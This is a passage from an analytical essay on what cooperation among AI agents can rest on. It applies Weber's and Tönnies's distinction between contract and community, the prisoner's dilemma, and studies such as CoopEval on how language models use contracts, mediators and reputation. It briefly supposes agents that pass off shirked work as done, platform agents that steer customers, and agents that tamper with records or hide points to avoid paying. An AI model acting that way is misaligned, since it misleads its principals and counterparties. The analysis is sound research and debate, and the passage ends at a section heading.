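# Contract or community: what cooperation among AI agents can rest on

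## Weber's two kinds of social relationship

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents of different principals have begun to deal with one another directly. In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with the company's model, Claude, about what they like to read. Each employee then sent an agent to haggle with colleagues' agents. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they traded for. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of such agents to grow up unplanned, closely connected to the human economy and too fast for people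 to oversee directly.

A swapped book changes hands at once, but many useful deals are slower and riskier. Suppose a publisher's agent agrees to check a museum's new catalogue, entry by entry, against the inventory. In return, the museum's agent agrees to search the archive for pictures the publisher needs and trace who holds the rights to them. Each job takes a night of computing, which the agent's principal pays for, and each agent delivers in the morning without having seen the other's work. Either agent could save the money and send something hurried that passes for the real thing.

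Cooperation can require sacrifices other than money. In the experiments of *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a model could take on more of the tasks it tends to avoid so that another model got more of its preferred tasks. Whatever the sacrifice, each agent needs some reason to rely on the other to make it.

A designer might try to secure cooperation among AI agents through rules, such as a contract that specifies the work and a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. Or the designer might want agents that keep their word or care what happens to the other party. Sociologists have had terms for a closely related distinction between human relationships since the late nineteenth century.

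### From Tönnies to Weber

The German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies, in *Community and Civil Society* (1887), divided human relationships into two kinds. Community (*Gemeinschaft*) covers the ties that people are born into or grow into, such as those between mother and child, couples, and siblings. Society (*Gesellschaft*) is the world outside, where people live side by side and deal with one another for their own gain. Tönnies thought that the bonds of community hold despite everything that divides its members, whereas people in society remain separate even though much connects them. They give something up only in exchange for something they prefer, and Tönnies calls contract the "custom and creed of commerce".

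Two agents with different principals start out on the terms of society. Tönnies's account of exchange also helps to show where their difficulty lies. He argued that giving and taking must happen at the same time in an exchange, and that the parties have something like a single will while the transaction lasts. A sale over a counter comes close to this, but a night's work does not, because each agent has already spent its principal's money by the time it learns what it got in return.

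Max Weber (1864–1920) adopted the contrast and made it more exact. His definitions come near the beginning of *Economy and Society*, which was edited by his widow and published after his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*. They appear in English in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of the first part of the book.

Weber started from a wider concept, the social relationship, which exists wherever several actors each take account of what the others do. An accidental collision between two cyclists is much like an event in nature, but if they swerve to miss each other, or trade insults afterwards, each is acting with the other in view. For Weber, a relationship is only the probability that people will go on acting in this mutually adjusted way. A friendship exists, for example, if people with certain known attitudes will probably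 behave in a certain manner. He deliberately left open what makes the behaviour probable, which the publisher's agent would need to know about the museum's agent. His division of relationships into communal and associative ones is a way of answering that question.

Weber calls a relationship communal (*Vergemeinschaftung*) to the extent that action within it rests on the parties' feeling, emotional or traditional, that they belong together. He calls it associative (*Vergesellschaftung*) to the extent that action within it rests on a rational adjustment of interests, or on an agreement made on similarly rational grounds. Those grounds can be "absolute values or reasons of expediency", a distinction that is important later in this report.

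Weber's examples of communal relationships include the religious brotherhood, the love affair, personal loyalty, the nation, the esprit de corps of a military unit and, as the clearest case, the family. The purest associative relationship is free market exchange, a compromise between opposed interests. Another is the association that people join to further their own purposes. A third is the association of people who serve a common cause without cultivating particular feelings for one another, such as a strictly rational sect, though Weber thought this seldom occurs in anything like a pure form.

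The words "in so far as" matter because Weber held that the great majority of relationships are partly communal and partly associative. Even a hard-headed merchant's tie to his customers can acquire an emotional value that goes beyond its usefulness. Any relationship that lasts and extends beyond the immediate business has some tendency in this direction, because the same people keep meeting and cannot confine themselves to what is technically necessary. Weber mentioned the school class, the workshop and the office. Communal relationships can also be partly associative. In a family, some members feel a real community of interests, while others exploit the family for their own ends. It is therefore better to ask how much of two agents' cooperation would survive if the feeling went, or if the advantage did, than to ask whether their relationship is communal or associative.

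Weber remarked that coercion of all sorts is very common in even the most intimate communal relationships, where one party is weaker in character than the other. Associative relationships often settle only part of a conflict, and the rivalry continues outside the area of compromise. A contract about one catalogue leaves the publisher and the museum free to bid against each other for the same photograph next week.

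Weber observed that the parties to a rational relationship can more easily put its content into maxims, rules that each expects the other to follow. A business contract, for example, is easier to put into words than love or personal loyalty. A third party or another program can check conduct against a stated rule, so associative relationships start with a practical advantage wherever somebody has to verify who did what.

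These definitions were Weber's second attempt. In *"Vergemeinschaftung" und "Vergesellschaftung" bei Max Weber*, the sociologist Klaus Lichtblau compares them with a 1913 essay in which Weber's test for association was whether someone had expressly laid down an order, by agreement or by force. A market as a whole has no such order for meeting everyone's needs, though people who use money behave as if it did. Weber therefore had to class the money economy as communal, despite its coldness, and in one manuscript he wrote of a "naked" market community. By 1920 his test was the rational pursuit of interests, which made the market associative, as most readers would expect. The later version is more useful for AI agents, many of which may trade with one another without ever settling a common set of rules.

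Lichtblau finds Weber's later definitions closer to Tönnies's usage than his earlier ones, with two reservations. Weber did not share Tönnies's view of community life as harmonious. He also declined to assign his two concepts to stages of history, whereas Tönnies held that an epoch of society follows an epoch of community. Weber's scheme does not imply that communal ties belong to the past, or that agents that start as strangers must remain strangers.

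### Four types of social action

Weber's two kinds of social relationship draw on his theory of action, which classifies action into four types by what guides the actor. A human curator who made the same promise as the museum's agent could keep it in any of these four ways.

She might do the night's work because the publisher will pay for it, or will remember if she does not. Weber calls this *zweckrational* action, meaning rational with regard to ends. The actor weighs the end, the means and the side effects against one another, and treats other people's likely behaviour as a condition to reckon with or a means to use.

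She might do it because she gave her word. This is *wertrational*, or value-rational, action, in which the actor does something because she believes it is right or owed, whatever the consequences. Weber's examples are people who do what duty, honour, a religious call, personal loyalty or some cause seems to require of them, even if they suffer for it. Such action always involves "commands" or "demands" that the actor feels obliged to fulfil.

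She might do it because she is fond of the publisher's editor, which makes her action affectual, meaning that emotion determines it. Or she might do it because the museum has always helped publishers and it has not occurred to her to do otherwise. That is traditional action, and Weber thought that most everyday conduct comes close to it. At its extreme, traditional action is an almost automatic response to a familiar stimulus and hardly counts as meaningful action.

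Value-rational and affectual action are both done for their own sake rather than for a further result. For Weber, a person acting value-rationally has consciously worked out which values govern her conduct and plans its details consistently with them, while a person acting from affection or anger need not have worked out anything. The difference will matter for AI agents because training a stated principle into a model is different from training in a warm attitude, and the two may fail on different occasions.

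From the standpoint of ends, value-rational conduct always has something irrational about it. The more absolute the value, the less the actor lets consequences influence her. The curator who keeps her word after the publisher has plainly broken his follows her principle against her interests. Weber thought that people mostly act this way only to a slight extent, but that such conduct is common and important enough to deserve its own type. He did not expect to find any of the four types in pure form. He compared such pure concepts to a physical calculation that assumes an absolute vacuum, which helps to explain real events even though no such vacuum is ever found.

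### Three bases of cooperation

Lichtblau points out that Weber's 1920 definitions group the four types of action in pairs. Emotional and traditional action go with communal relationships, while the two rational types, weighing ends and acting on a value, go with associative ones. So a person who keeps a contract purely from a sense of duty, at a loss and with nobody watching, is still in an associative relationship, a case that the everyday contrast between cold contract and warm community leaves out.

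Weber wrote that, at the rational extreme, a party to an agreement acts either on the belief that the obligation is binding or on the expectation that the other party will keep to it. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he described people who exchange promises about their future conduct. Each counts on the other to some degree and plans around the other's likely behaviour. Each is also moved, in part, by the value he places on his duty to keep the agreement as he understands it. Expediency and obligation are therefore separate reasons to keep the same contract, and Weber judged that an order people follow from expediency alone is generally much less stable than one they regard as binding.

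The two sides may also cooperate for different reasons. Weber noted that friendship, loyalty or fidelity to contracts on one side may meet with an entirely different attitude on the other. The publisher's agent might keep the bargain because it treats agreements as binding, and the museum's agent only because of the deposit. As long as nothing strains the arrangement, both agents do their jobs and an onlooker cannot tell which agent has which reason.

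Cooperation between agents therefore has three possible bases. The labels are plainer than Weber's, and the last column relates them to his terms.

| Basis | Why the agent does the work | When the reason lapses | In Weber's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement plus self-interest | Keeping the agreement pays better than breaking it | When breaking it becomes cheaper | Associative, from expediency |
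| Felt obligation to keep agreements | It agreed to do the work | When the agreement ends, or if there never was one | Associative, value-rational |
| Care or belonging | The other's outcome counts for its own sake, or the two belong together | When the care or the tie fades | Communal where there is belonging; care alone is not enough |

A few changes to the story show how the three differ. If the museum's agent learns at midnight that the deposit has lapsed and that nobody will ever hear how the deal turned out, an agent working only from expediency has no reason to continue, while one that holds itself bound by agreements carries on. If instead the publisher has dropped the book and no longer needs any pictures, an agent with a strict sense of obligation finishes the search or asks to be released from its promise, while one that cares about the publisher's interests looks for something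 that would help. If the two agents had never made a deal and the publisher's agent simply turned up in difficulties, care would give the museum's agent a reason to help, and belonging might too. Fidelity to agreements would not, and expediency would do so only if the museum's agent hoped for a favour in return.

Care and belonging share a row because both make the other party matter in itself, but one can exist without the other. Economists say that someone has an other-regarding preference when he gives weight to another's outcome for its own sake. A passer-by who pulls a stranger out of a canal has that preference but need not feel that the two of them belong together, and only that feeling makes a relationship communal in Weber's sense.

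Unlike enforcement, felt obligation and care or belonging are dispositions, lasting tendencies to act in a certain way that come from the agent and not from outside rules. The two together can be called "shared dispositions". They need to be shared because a faithful agent is easy to exploit when the others are faithless. The line between rules and dispositions differs from Weber's line between associative and communal relationships. Felt obligation falls on the associative side of Weber's line, with the contract, even though it is a disposition of the agent. Someone who doubts that software can belong to anything might still think it possible, and important, to build agents that keep their promises when doing so is not to their advantage.

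Weber was writing about human beings, so the word "felt" needs to be used cautiously when the agent is a program. At least to begin with, the argument requires only that the agent's behavior show a tendency to keep agreements even when breaking them would go unpunished. Whether conviction, habit or no inner state at all lies behind that tendency is a separate question.

### The prisoner's dilemma

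The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to make the agents' difficulty precise. The game is named after a story about two prisoners who can each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. The deal between the publisher and the museum fits it with simple numbers. Each principal starts with 1 unit. A night's honest work takes 1 unit from the side that does it and gives 2 units to the side that receives it. A side cooperates if it does the work and defects if it shirks.

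Each principal starts with 1 unit. If both agents cooperate, each principal spends 1 on the work its agent does and gains 2 from the work it receives, so it ends with 2. If both defect, each principal keeps its 1. If only one defects, its principal keeps its 1 and gains 2, ending with 3, while the other principal spends its 1, gets nothing and ends with 0. In the table, the publisher's payoff comes first in each pair.

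| | Museum's agent cooperates | Museum's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Publisher's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the museum's agent cooperates, the publisher's agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the museum's agent defects, the publisher's agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit in either case, so the publisher's agent does not need to guess what the other will do. The same reasoning applies to the museum's agent. Two agents that each do the best they can for their principals therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

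Cheating here reduces the total value as well as moving some of it from one side to the other. A lone defector gains 1 compared with honest dealing, and its victim loses 2. Together the principals have 4 units if both agents work, 3 if one works, and 2 if neither does.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. A lone defector must do best, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, with a lone cooperator last. Experimenters often choose other numbers and disguise the choice. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), AI models played an "investment game" with a green project and a blue one. Green meant cooperation and blue meant defection. Two players who both chose green got 5 points each, while a player who chose blue against a partner's green got 7 and left the partner with 2. The game used neutral colours because a subject may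 pick a nice-sounding option just to look nice. The models also took quizzes on the rules before they played, which is a sensible precaution because a model that has misread the payoffs may look generous by accident.

Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by departing alone. From mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its principal's payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to defection. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can raise its principal's payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. From mutual defection, an agent that switches alone lowers its principal's payoff from 1 to 0.

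Both principals would gain if both agents switched together, but neither agent can bring that about by its own choice. Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because if breaking a promise carries no penalty, the payoffs stay the same. An equilibrium is a point at which parties who consider only the payoffs in the table have no reason to change what they are doing. It is not a recommendation or even a safe forecast, and the payoffs in this table count only what each principal gains or loses.

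Each of the three bases of cooperation addresses the problem differently. Enforcement changes the payoffs. If a defector forfeits a deposit of 2 units, defecting against an honest partner yields 1 instead of 3, and honest work becomes the better choice. Felt obligation leaves the payoffs unchanged. An agent that treats its promise as binding knows that defection would bring its principal 3, but does not consider defection an option once it has agreed to work. An agent that cares about the other side also knows this, but weighs the 3 against the 0 that the other principal would receive.

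## The view that contract and mechanism are enough

A designer who studies the payoffs of the catalogue deal may decide that they are the whole problem. If honest work paid better than shirking, two agents that cared nothing for each other would both work honestly, and nobody would need to know what either agent was like. On this view, designers should secure cooperation through mechanisms, which are rules or institutions that make cooperation each party's best choice. The most familiar mechanism is a contract.

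### The case for relying on rules

An agent's job is to serve its principal. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025), a report written with the company of that name, describes a "standard model" in which people delegate their preferences to an agent and the agent pursues them rationally. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to want the same things from AI agents as from human ones: ability, knowledge of what the client wants, and faithfulness to it. A museum whose agent did a free night's work out of sympathy for the publisher would have reason to complain, much like a house seller whose estate agent let the price drop because he liked the buyers.

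Competition adds to the pressure, because people will compare what their agents earn and switch to the ones that earn more. An agent that cooperates with everybody loses money to agents that never cooperate, so it will tend to lose users. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that agents that learn independently in one-off social dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

The museum also has no say in who builds the publisher's agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them, and warn that the borrowed agents may steer customers towards the platform's interests. Developers can train a model to be considerate, and users can prompt it to be, but Tewolde and colleagues object that both methods work only if developers and users choose to apply them. The museum therefore needs some protection against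 the agents of developers and users who don't.

They therefore looked for "morality-agnostic" arrangements, which would produce cooperation even among agents that care only about their own gain. They describe this work as orthogonal to efforts to make models nicer, so it does not imply that those efforts are useless. The view that mechanisms are enough is stronger, because it combines their results with the claim that designers need nothing else.

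A mechanism must leave every agent free to act as it could have before, and it must not bring in value from outside. Several common devices meet both conditions but fail to resolve the dilemma, including unenforced talk and a third party that only recommends what each side should do. An agent that receives such a recommendation still does better by defecting.

### Contract, mediator and repetition on the standard payoffs

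Suppose the publisher's and the museum's agents sign a contract. If one side shirks while the other works, the shirker pays the worker *t* units. If both work or both shirk, nobody pays. The publisher's payoff again comes first in each pair.

| | Museum's agent cooperates | Museum's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| Publisher's agent defects | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

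If the museum's agent works, the publisher's agent gets 2 by working and 3 − *t* by shirking. If the museum's agent shirks, the publisher's agent gets *t* by working and 1 by shirking. Working is better in both cases once the payment *t* exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.5, for example, working yields 2 rather than 1.5 in the first case and 1.5 rather than 1 in the second. The payment removes the incentive to shirk and compensates an agent that works if the other shirks. Since both agents then work, neither has to pay.

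This kind of contract came into AI research through reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let these programs agree to transfer reward to one another under stated conditions. Their worked prisoner's dilemma also uses a payment of 1.5. The researchers also tested contracts in more complex simulated worlds, including Cleanup, where apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean, and Harvest, where apples grow back slowly if everyone picks greedily. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues published the journal version in 2024 under nearly the same title. The researchers had to write the possible contracts by hand.

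A mediator achieves the same result without payments. It is a third party that announces its plan in advance and can act for any agent that delegates to it. Here the plan is to do both jobs honestly if both agents delegate, and to shirk on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The mediator could be a computing service to which each agent hands its budget for the night. The publisher's agent now has three options, and the table gives its principal's payoff for each.

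| | Museum's agent cooperates | Museum's agent defects | Museum's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Publisher's agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Publisher's agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the museum's agent delegates too. This depends on the condition in the plan. If the mediator worked honestly for anyone who delegated, an agent that delegated alone would get 0, and the agents would face the original dilemma again when deciding whether to delegate.

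Repetition needs neither payments nor a third party. Suppose that the museum and the publisher make the same deal again and again, and that after each deal there is a probability *δ* of another. Both agents follow a strict policy: work honestly until somebody shirks, then shirk forever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, which comes to 2/(1 − *δ*). An agent that shirks straight away gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

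2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so honest work yields at least as much as cheating only if *δ*, the chance of another deal, is at least one half. If that chance is 0.8, the expected total is 10 for honest work and 7 for immediate cheating. If it is 0.25, the totals are about 2.7 for honest work and 3.3 for cheating.

The agents must not know which deal will be the last. If both knew it was the tenth, neither would lose anything by shirking on it. Good behaviour on the ninth could then earn no reward on the tenth, so they would shirk on the ninth too and, by the same reasoning, on every deal before it.

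Reputation extends the idea to agents that may never meet again. The museum's agent deals with a different partner each time, but every new partner can see how it behaved before. If it cheats the publisher, it loses the cooperation of a library next week. But an observer who sees only a list of an agent's own actions cannot tell whether it shirked to cheat an honest partner or to punish a known cheat. The observer also has to know what the partner had done earlier, and what the partner's partners had done before that.

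*CoopEval* combines these results in one theorem. It applies to any game with an equilibrium *s*\* and another outcome *a* that gives every player more, so that *u*ᵢ(*a*) > *u*ᵢ(*s*\*) for each player *i*. In such a game, a suitable contract or mediator can sustain *a* among purely self-interested players. Repetition can also sustain it, as can reputation with full records, if another round is likely enough. In each case, the proof has everyone play their part in *a* and fall back on *s*\* if anyone deviates. The resulting equilibrium is also "subgame perfect", which means that each strategy remains a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Agents therefore threaten only what it would be in their interest to carry out.

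### How language models used the mechanisms

The theorem covers ideal reasoners. Tewolde and colleagues tested six real models, the newest from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played in every possible combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

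They played four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the catalogue deal. In a public goods game, three players each had 1 unit. Contributions grew by half and all three players shared the total equally, so a player who contributed 1 unit got only half a unit back from it. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5, with a bonus for the lower price and a penalty for the higher. Undercutting the other seller by one step always looks attractive, and following that reasoning leads both down to 2. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the proceeds.

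The models also had to design the contracts and mediators. Each model proposed one, all of them voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to sign or delegate. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. Contracts negotiated in open conversation raise further difficulties, which the next section covers.

To compare the games, the researchers put all scores on one scale, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first column of figures below shows the average when all six models are equally common. The second shows the result after better-scoring models had spread, a step explained below.

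| Mechanism | Share of the cooperative gain | Share after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it mostly kept its money in the public goods game. A contract moved the same models most of the way to full cooperation.

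The averages hide large differences between games. Repetition secured 89% of the gain in the trust game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about a third in the traveller's dilemma and in the public goods game. The public goods game is harder partly because it has three players, so an agent that stops contributing to punish one shirker also punishes the honest third player. In that game, mediators secured a little under half of the gain. Contracts stayed above 70% in all four games, perhaps because a contract can make the shirker alone pay.

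One good proposal was often enough, since the models could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

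Reputation worked surprisingly badly given its strong theoretical support. Models sensibly defected nearly every time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Giving them the longer records that the theorem calls for made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that models may handle long histories poorly, and that a few defectors may undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. An economy of agents that mostly meet as strangers would need to rely heavily on reputation, so this weakness is more serious for the view than it appears from the average scores.

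### What happens when better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table shows the results of a test of the argument from competition. The test uses replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary theory in which types that score well become more common. This could represent users gradually abandoning agents that earn them less. All six models begin with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies every model's share by *e* raised to the power of 0.1 times its average payoff against the current mix, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If a model scores one point more than a rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's grows by about 10.5% per step. At that rate, the ratio would be nearly 150 times as large after 50 steps. The researchers ran 1,000 steps.

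Without a mechanism, this process made a poor situation worse. GPT-4o's occasional cooperation had benefited the other models, so GPT-4o scored lowest and died out. The survivors then had nobody left to exploit, and the share of the cooperative gain fell from 7% to 2%. People who distrust dispositions expect agents that cooperate without protection to disappear, and even the agents that exploited them to end up worse off.

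With a contract, a mediator or repetition, the same process brought the population to almost complete cooperation. Under a contract with a large enough payment, a shirker earns less than an honest worker would in its place, so competition removes the shirkers. Repetition is the most impressive of the three because cooperation rose from 59% to 99% without an outside party to enforce it.

The process can also reverse early rankings. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen scored second best among the six at first but second worst once the population had changed. Under contracts, Claude was sometimes "overly nice" at first, in the researchers' words, and lost points to occasional defectors, but it did better as they became rarer. Some of the Gemini models' average scores under contracts exceeded 100%, which is possible because a contract moves points from one player to another. A contract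 can therefore produce a good total even when an unwary agent loses points to another player.

The selection in these calculations was limited to six fixed models. The researchers did not train a model to find loopholes in the contracts, and they leave agents built for such purposes to future work. The results show that competition among existing general-purpose models can favour cooperation under good rules, but not that the rules would still work among competing agents whose makers had studied them beforehand.

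### The instruction to maximise points

The prompt gave every model the objective of maximising its own total points. This is the right instruction for testing whether cooperation can work without goodwill, because if agents instructed to be selfish still cooperate, the mechanism's success does not depend on their kindness. Game theory similarly assumes that a player's payoffs capture everything the player cares about.

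The 7% figure also does not measure how considerate these models are, because a model that defects on instruction may behave quite differently when its user asks it to be fair, or merely to get a catalogue checked. According to another AI model's classification of their reasons, the players mostly appealed to their own payoffs and to equilibrium, and hardly ever to social norms or a dislike of unequal outcomes. Most of those reasons restate the instruction, so they are weak evidence of what the models would consider without it.

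The experiment also cannot show whether care or a sense of obligation would add anything where a mechanism already works, or make up for one that works badly. To find out, researchers would have to run the same games with several different instructions. The models were also limited to the moves the game offered, so they could not tamper with the record of who had defected or hide their points to avoid a payment. An agent that had access to email and bank accounts and really did maximise its principal's gain would have these options too.

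### The equilibrium in which everyone defects

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, but Tewolde and colleagues state that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. If the museum's agent will refuse every contract, the publisher's agent gains nothing by signing, because the contract needs both signatures. If the museum's agent will not delegate, delegating alone brings the publisher no more than shirking does. And if one agent will shirk in every round, the other does best to shirk in every round too.

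Contracts and mediators therefore seem to require some confidence in the other agent, but very little. If the publisher's agent signs a contract with a payment above 1, it gets 2 if the museum's agent also signs and plays the original game if it does not, so refusing can never do better. Delegating to the mediator is likewise never worse for the publisher's agent than not delegating, whatever the museum's agent does. Even a suspicious agent can therefore sign or delegate in case the other does too.

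Repetition does not protect an agent that cooperates first. If the publisher's agent works honestly on the first night and the museum's agent turns out to be a shirker, the publisher loses 1 unit that no later round gives back. The agent's decision to begin honestly depends on what it expects of its partner, and the mechanism does not supply that expectation. A widespread habit of starting with cooperation could supply it, but such a habit is a disposition. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen frequently defected in the first round.

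Contracts can go further and remove the bad equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if only one agent may propose a contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the largest possible joint payoff. In the catalogue deal, the publisher's agent could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer under which the museum pays 0.9 units on signing, and after that a shirker owes an honest partner 1.5. Both agents then work. The publisher ends with 2.9 and the museum with 1.1, which is more than the 1 the museum would get by refusing. The proposer can keep nearly the whole gain from cooperation, so it wants to propose a contract that makes that gain as large as possible.

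This arrangement is unfair to the museum, which does half the work and receives a tenth of a unit for it. If both sides can propose and vote, as in *CoopEval*, each has a say in the terms, but universal refusal becomes an equilibrium again. A designer who relies on contracts has to decide which of these problems to accept, and self-interested agents will not agree on the answer, because each would prefer to be the one that proposes.

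### Who enforces the contract

A more basic objection is that the proofs and experiments assume enforcement from the start. In the reinforcement-learning work, an agent cannot break a contract it has accepted. In *CoopEval*, the program that runs the game has an exact record of what each player did and moves the points accordingly. The publisher's agent has no such program. When it receives a checked catalogue, somebody has to find out whether the checking was careful work or quick guesswork.

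Poor detection calls for larger penalties, and these soon exceed what the parties have to lose. Suppose an inspection catches shirking with probability *p*. The expected payment is then *p* × *t*, which must exceed 1, so *t* must be greater than 1/*p*. If inspections catch one case in four, the payment has to be more than 4 units. A principal that began with 1 unit and reached 3 by cheating cannot pay that much unless it set the money aside beforehand or has other assets that a court can reach.

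Economists can reply with Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using markets do much to explain how economies are organised, including which tasks companies keep in-house. Those costs come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people have kept them. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents could do all of these things at very low cost. No lawyer would find it worthwhile to draft a contract for one night's catalogue work, but an agent might draft one in seconds, and another might check a large sample of the entries afterwards. In the arithmetic above, cheap inspection raises *p* and makes the necessary payment affordable again.

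The argument extends from contracts to whole markets. Economists have long known of arrangements that work well in theory but demand too much information or supervision in practice, and agents may make them workable. Companies have already taken some small steps. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages, so that heavy users pay for the load they impose.

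The evidence for these claims is mostly economic reasoning, since large markets run by agents hardly existed when the paper appeared. The paper also describes problems that the same fall in costs could cause. If agents can write job applications at almost no cost, employers may receive far too many, even though each applicant acts sensibly. Rothschild's published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that large platforms may stop their agents from communicating freely with outsiders to keep their customers. Lower contracting costs would do little to help agents whose platforms prevent them from dealing with each other.

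*Virtual Agent Economies* offers a more detailed plan for such markets. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday apartment for their users. One could give way in return for virtual currency, then spend it on something that matters more to its user. If every user started with the same amount, a user's wealth would not help their agent outbid the rest, though the paper concedes that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly. Software contracts would carry out agreed outcomes automatically. Marketplaces would issue digitally signed records of completed deals for later partners to check, and regulators could shut out an offender by withdrawing its credentials. False reports and easily created new identities threaten any such system, as a later section discusses.

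Although the plan is a detailed proposal for agent markets, it does not claim that market rules are enough. It expects automated overseers to be necessary, but says they will fail without laws and institutions behind them. It also allows for a role for agents' dispositions. Fair outcomes may come from a process outside the agents or from agents with a built-in aversion to inequality, and different uses may call for different methods.

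Weber doubted that orders resting on expediency alone are stable, and his doubt applies to these markets too. A defender of contracts can point to a real advantage over human commerce. Weber's merchants had to decide each time whether to pay, while a contract that transfers the money automatically leaves the debtor nothing to decide. But the transfer depends on a report of whether the work was done, and an inspector who finds that the museum's agent skipped half the catalogue still has to decide whether to say so.

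## The view that contracts depend on obligations they do not create

The museum and the publisher could write a contract for the inspector too, with a bonus for accurate reports. But somebody would then have to judge the reports, and that person would need a contract to ensure their honesty. Eventually the parties have to rely on someone who reports truthfully because that is the job. This view holds that contracts work only where people, or agents, already accept duties that no contract created, above all the duty to keep agreements. The agents must feel this obligation, which Weber put in the same category as the contract itself, but they need not like each other or care how the other fares.

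### Durkheim's reply to Spencer

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the classic case for this view in 1893, against the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer expected industrial society to become a large network of private bargains, in which people owe one another only what they have agreed to. Durkheim thought such a society would soon break down, because people who come together out of self-interest today can become enemies tomorrow, and nothing ties them to each other once they have completed an exchange.

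Durkheim's main argument is that the parties to a contract cannot settle all its terms in advance. People who work together for long need to know what each owes if circumstances change, but they cannot foresee every change. Nor could they bargain over every possible event each time they bought something, travelled or took a room at an inn. Contract law settles most of these terms for them. The French civil code of his day bound the parties to whatever fairness, custom or statute attached to their kind of agreement, as well as to the terms they had written down. A judge could give a debtor more time regardless of what the contract said, and would not enforce an agreement with an illegal purpose. Trades and professions added strict duties that appeared in no code. Anyone who signs a contract therefore takes on obligations they never discussed and may never have heard of.

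In *Toward a Sociology of Contract*, Krippner and Flores (2024) trace the argument through Durkheim's later lectures on older kinds of agreement. In a blood covenant, two people mixed their blood and so became one, and this union bound them more than any pledge. A solemn contract existed only if the parties performed a ritual with an exact form of words. Modern contracts need only the parties' consent, but Durkheim thought that "a contract is not sufficient in itself" and that its force still came from outside, now from law and general morality.

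Durkheim showed that contracts need a background of rules, but this leaves open whether the parties must also believe in those rules, a question on which Weber had more to say. Law is itself a mechanism, so a designer who wants agents to trade on rules alone can write default terms into the marketplace, as the French code did for buyers and sellers, without asking whether any agent feels bound by them. Krippner and Flores contrast Durkheim with the American Legal Realists, early twentieth-century writers such as Robert Hale and Morris Cohen, who denied that contract was an empty form supported from outside. The Realists held that the state lends some of its power to private parties when it enforces their bargains, so power and inequality are part of the contract from the start. In experiments with AI agents, the program that transfers the points has the state's role.

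### Weber on stability, and on contracts that made brothers

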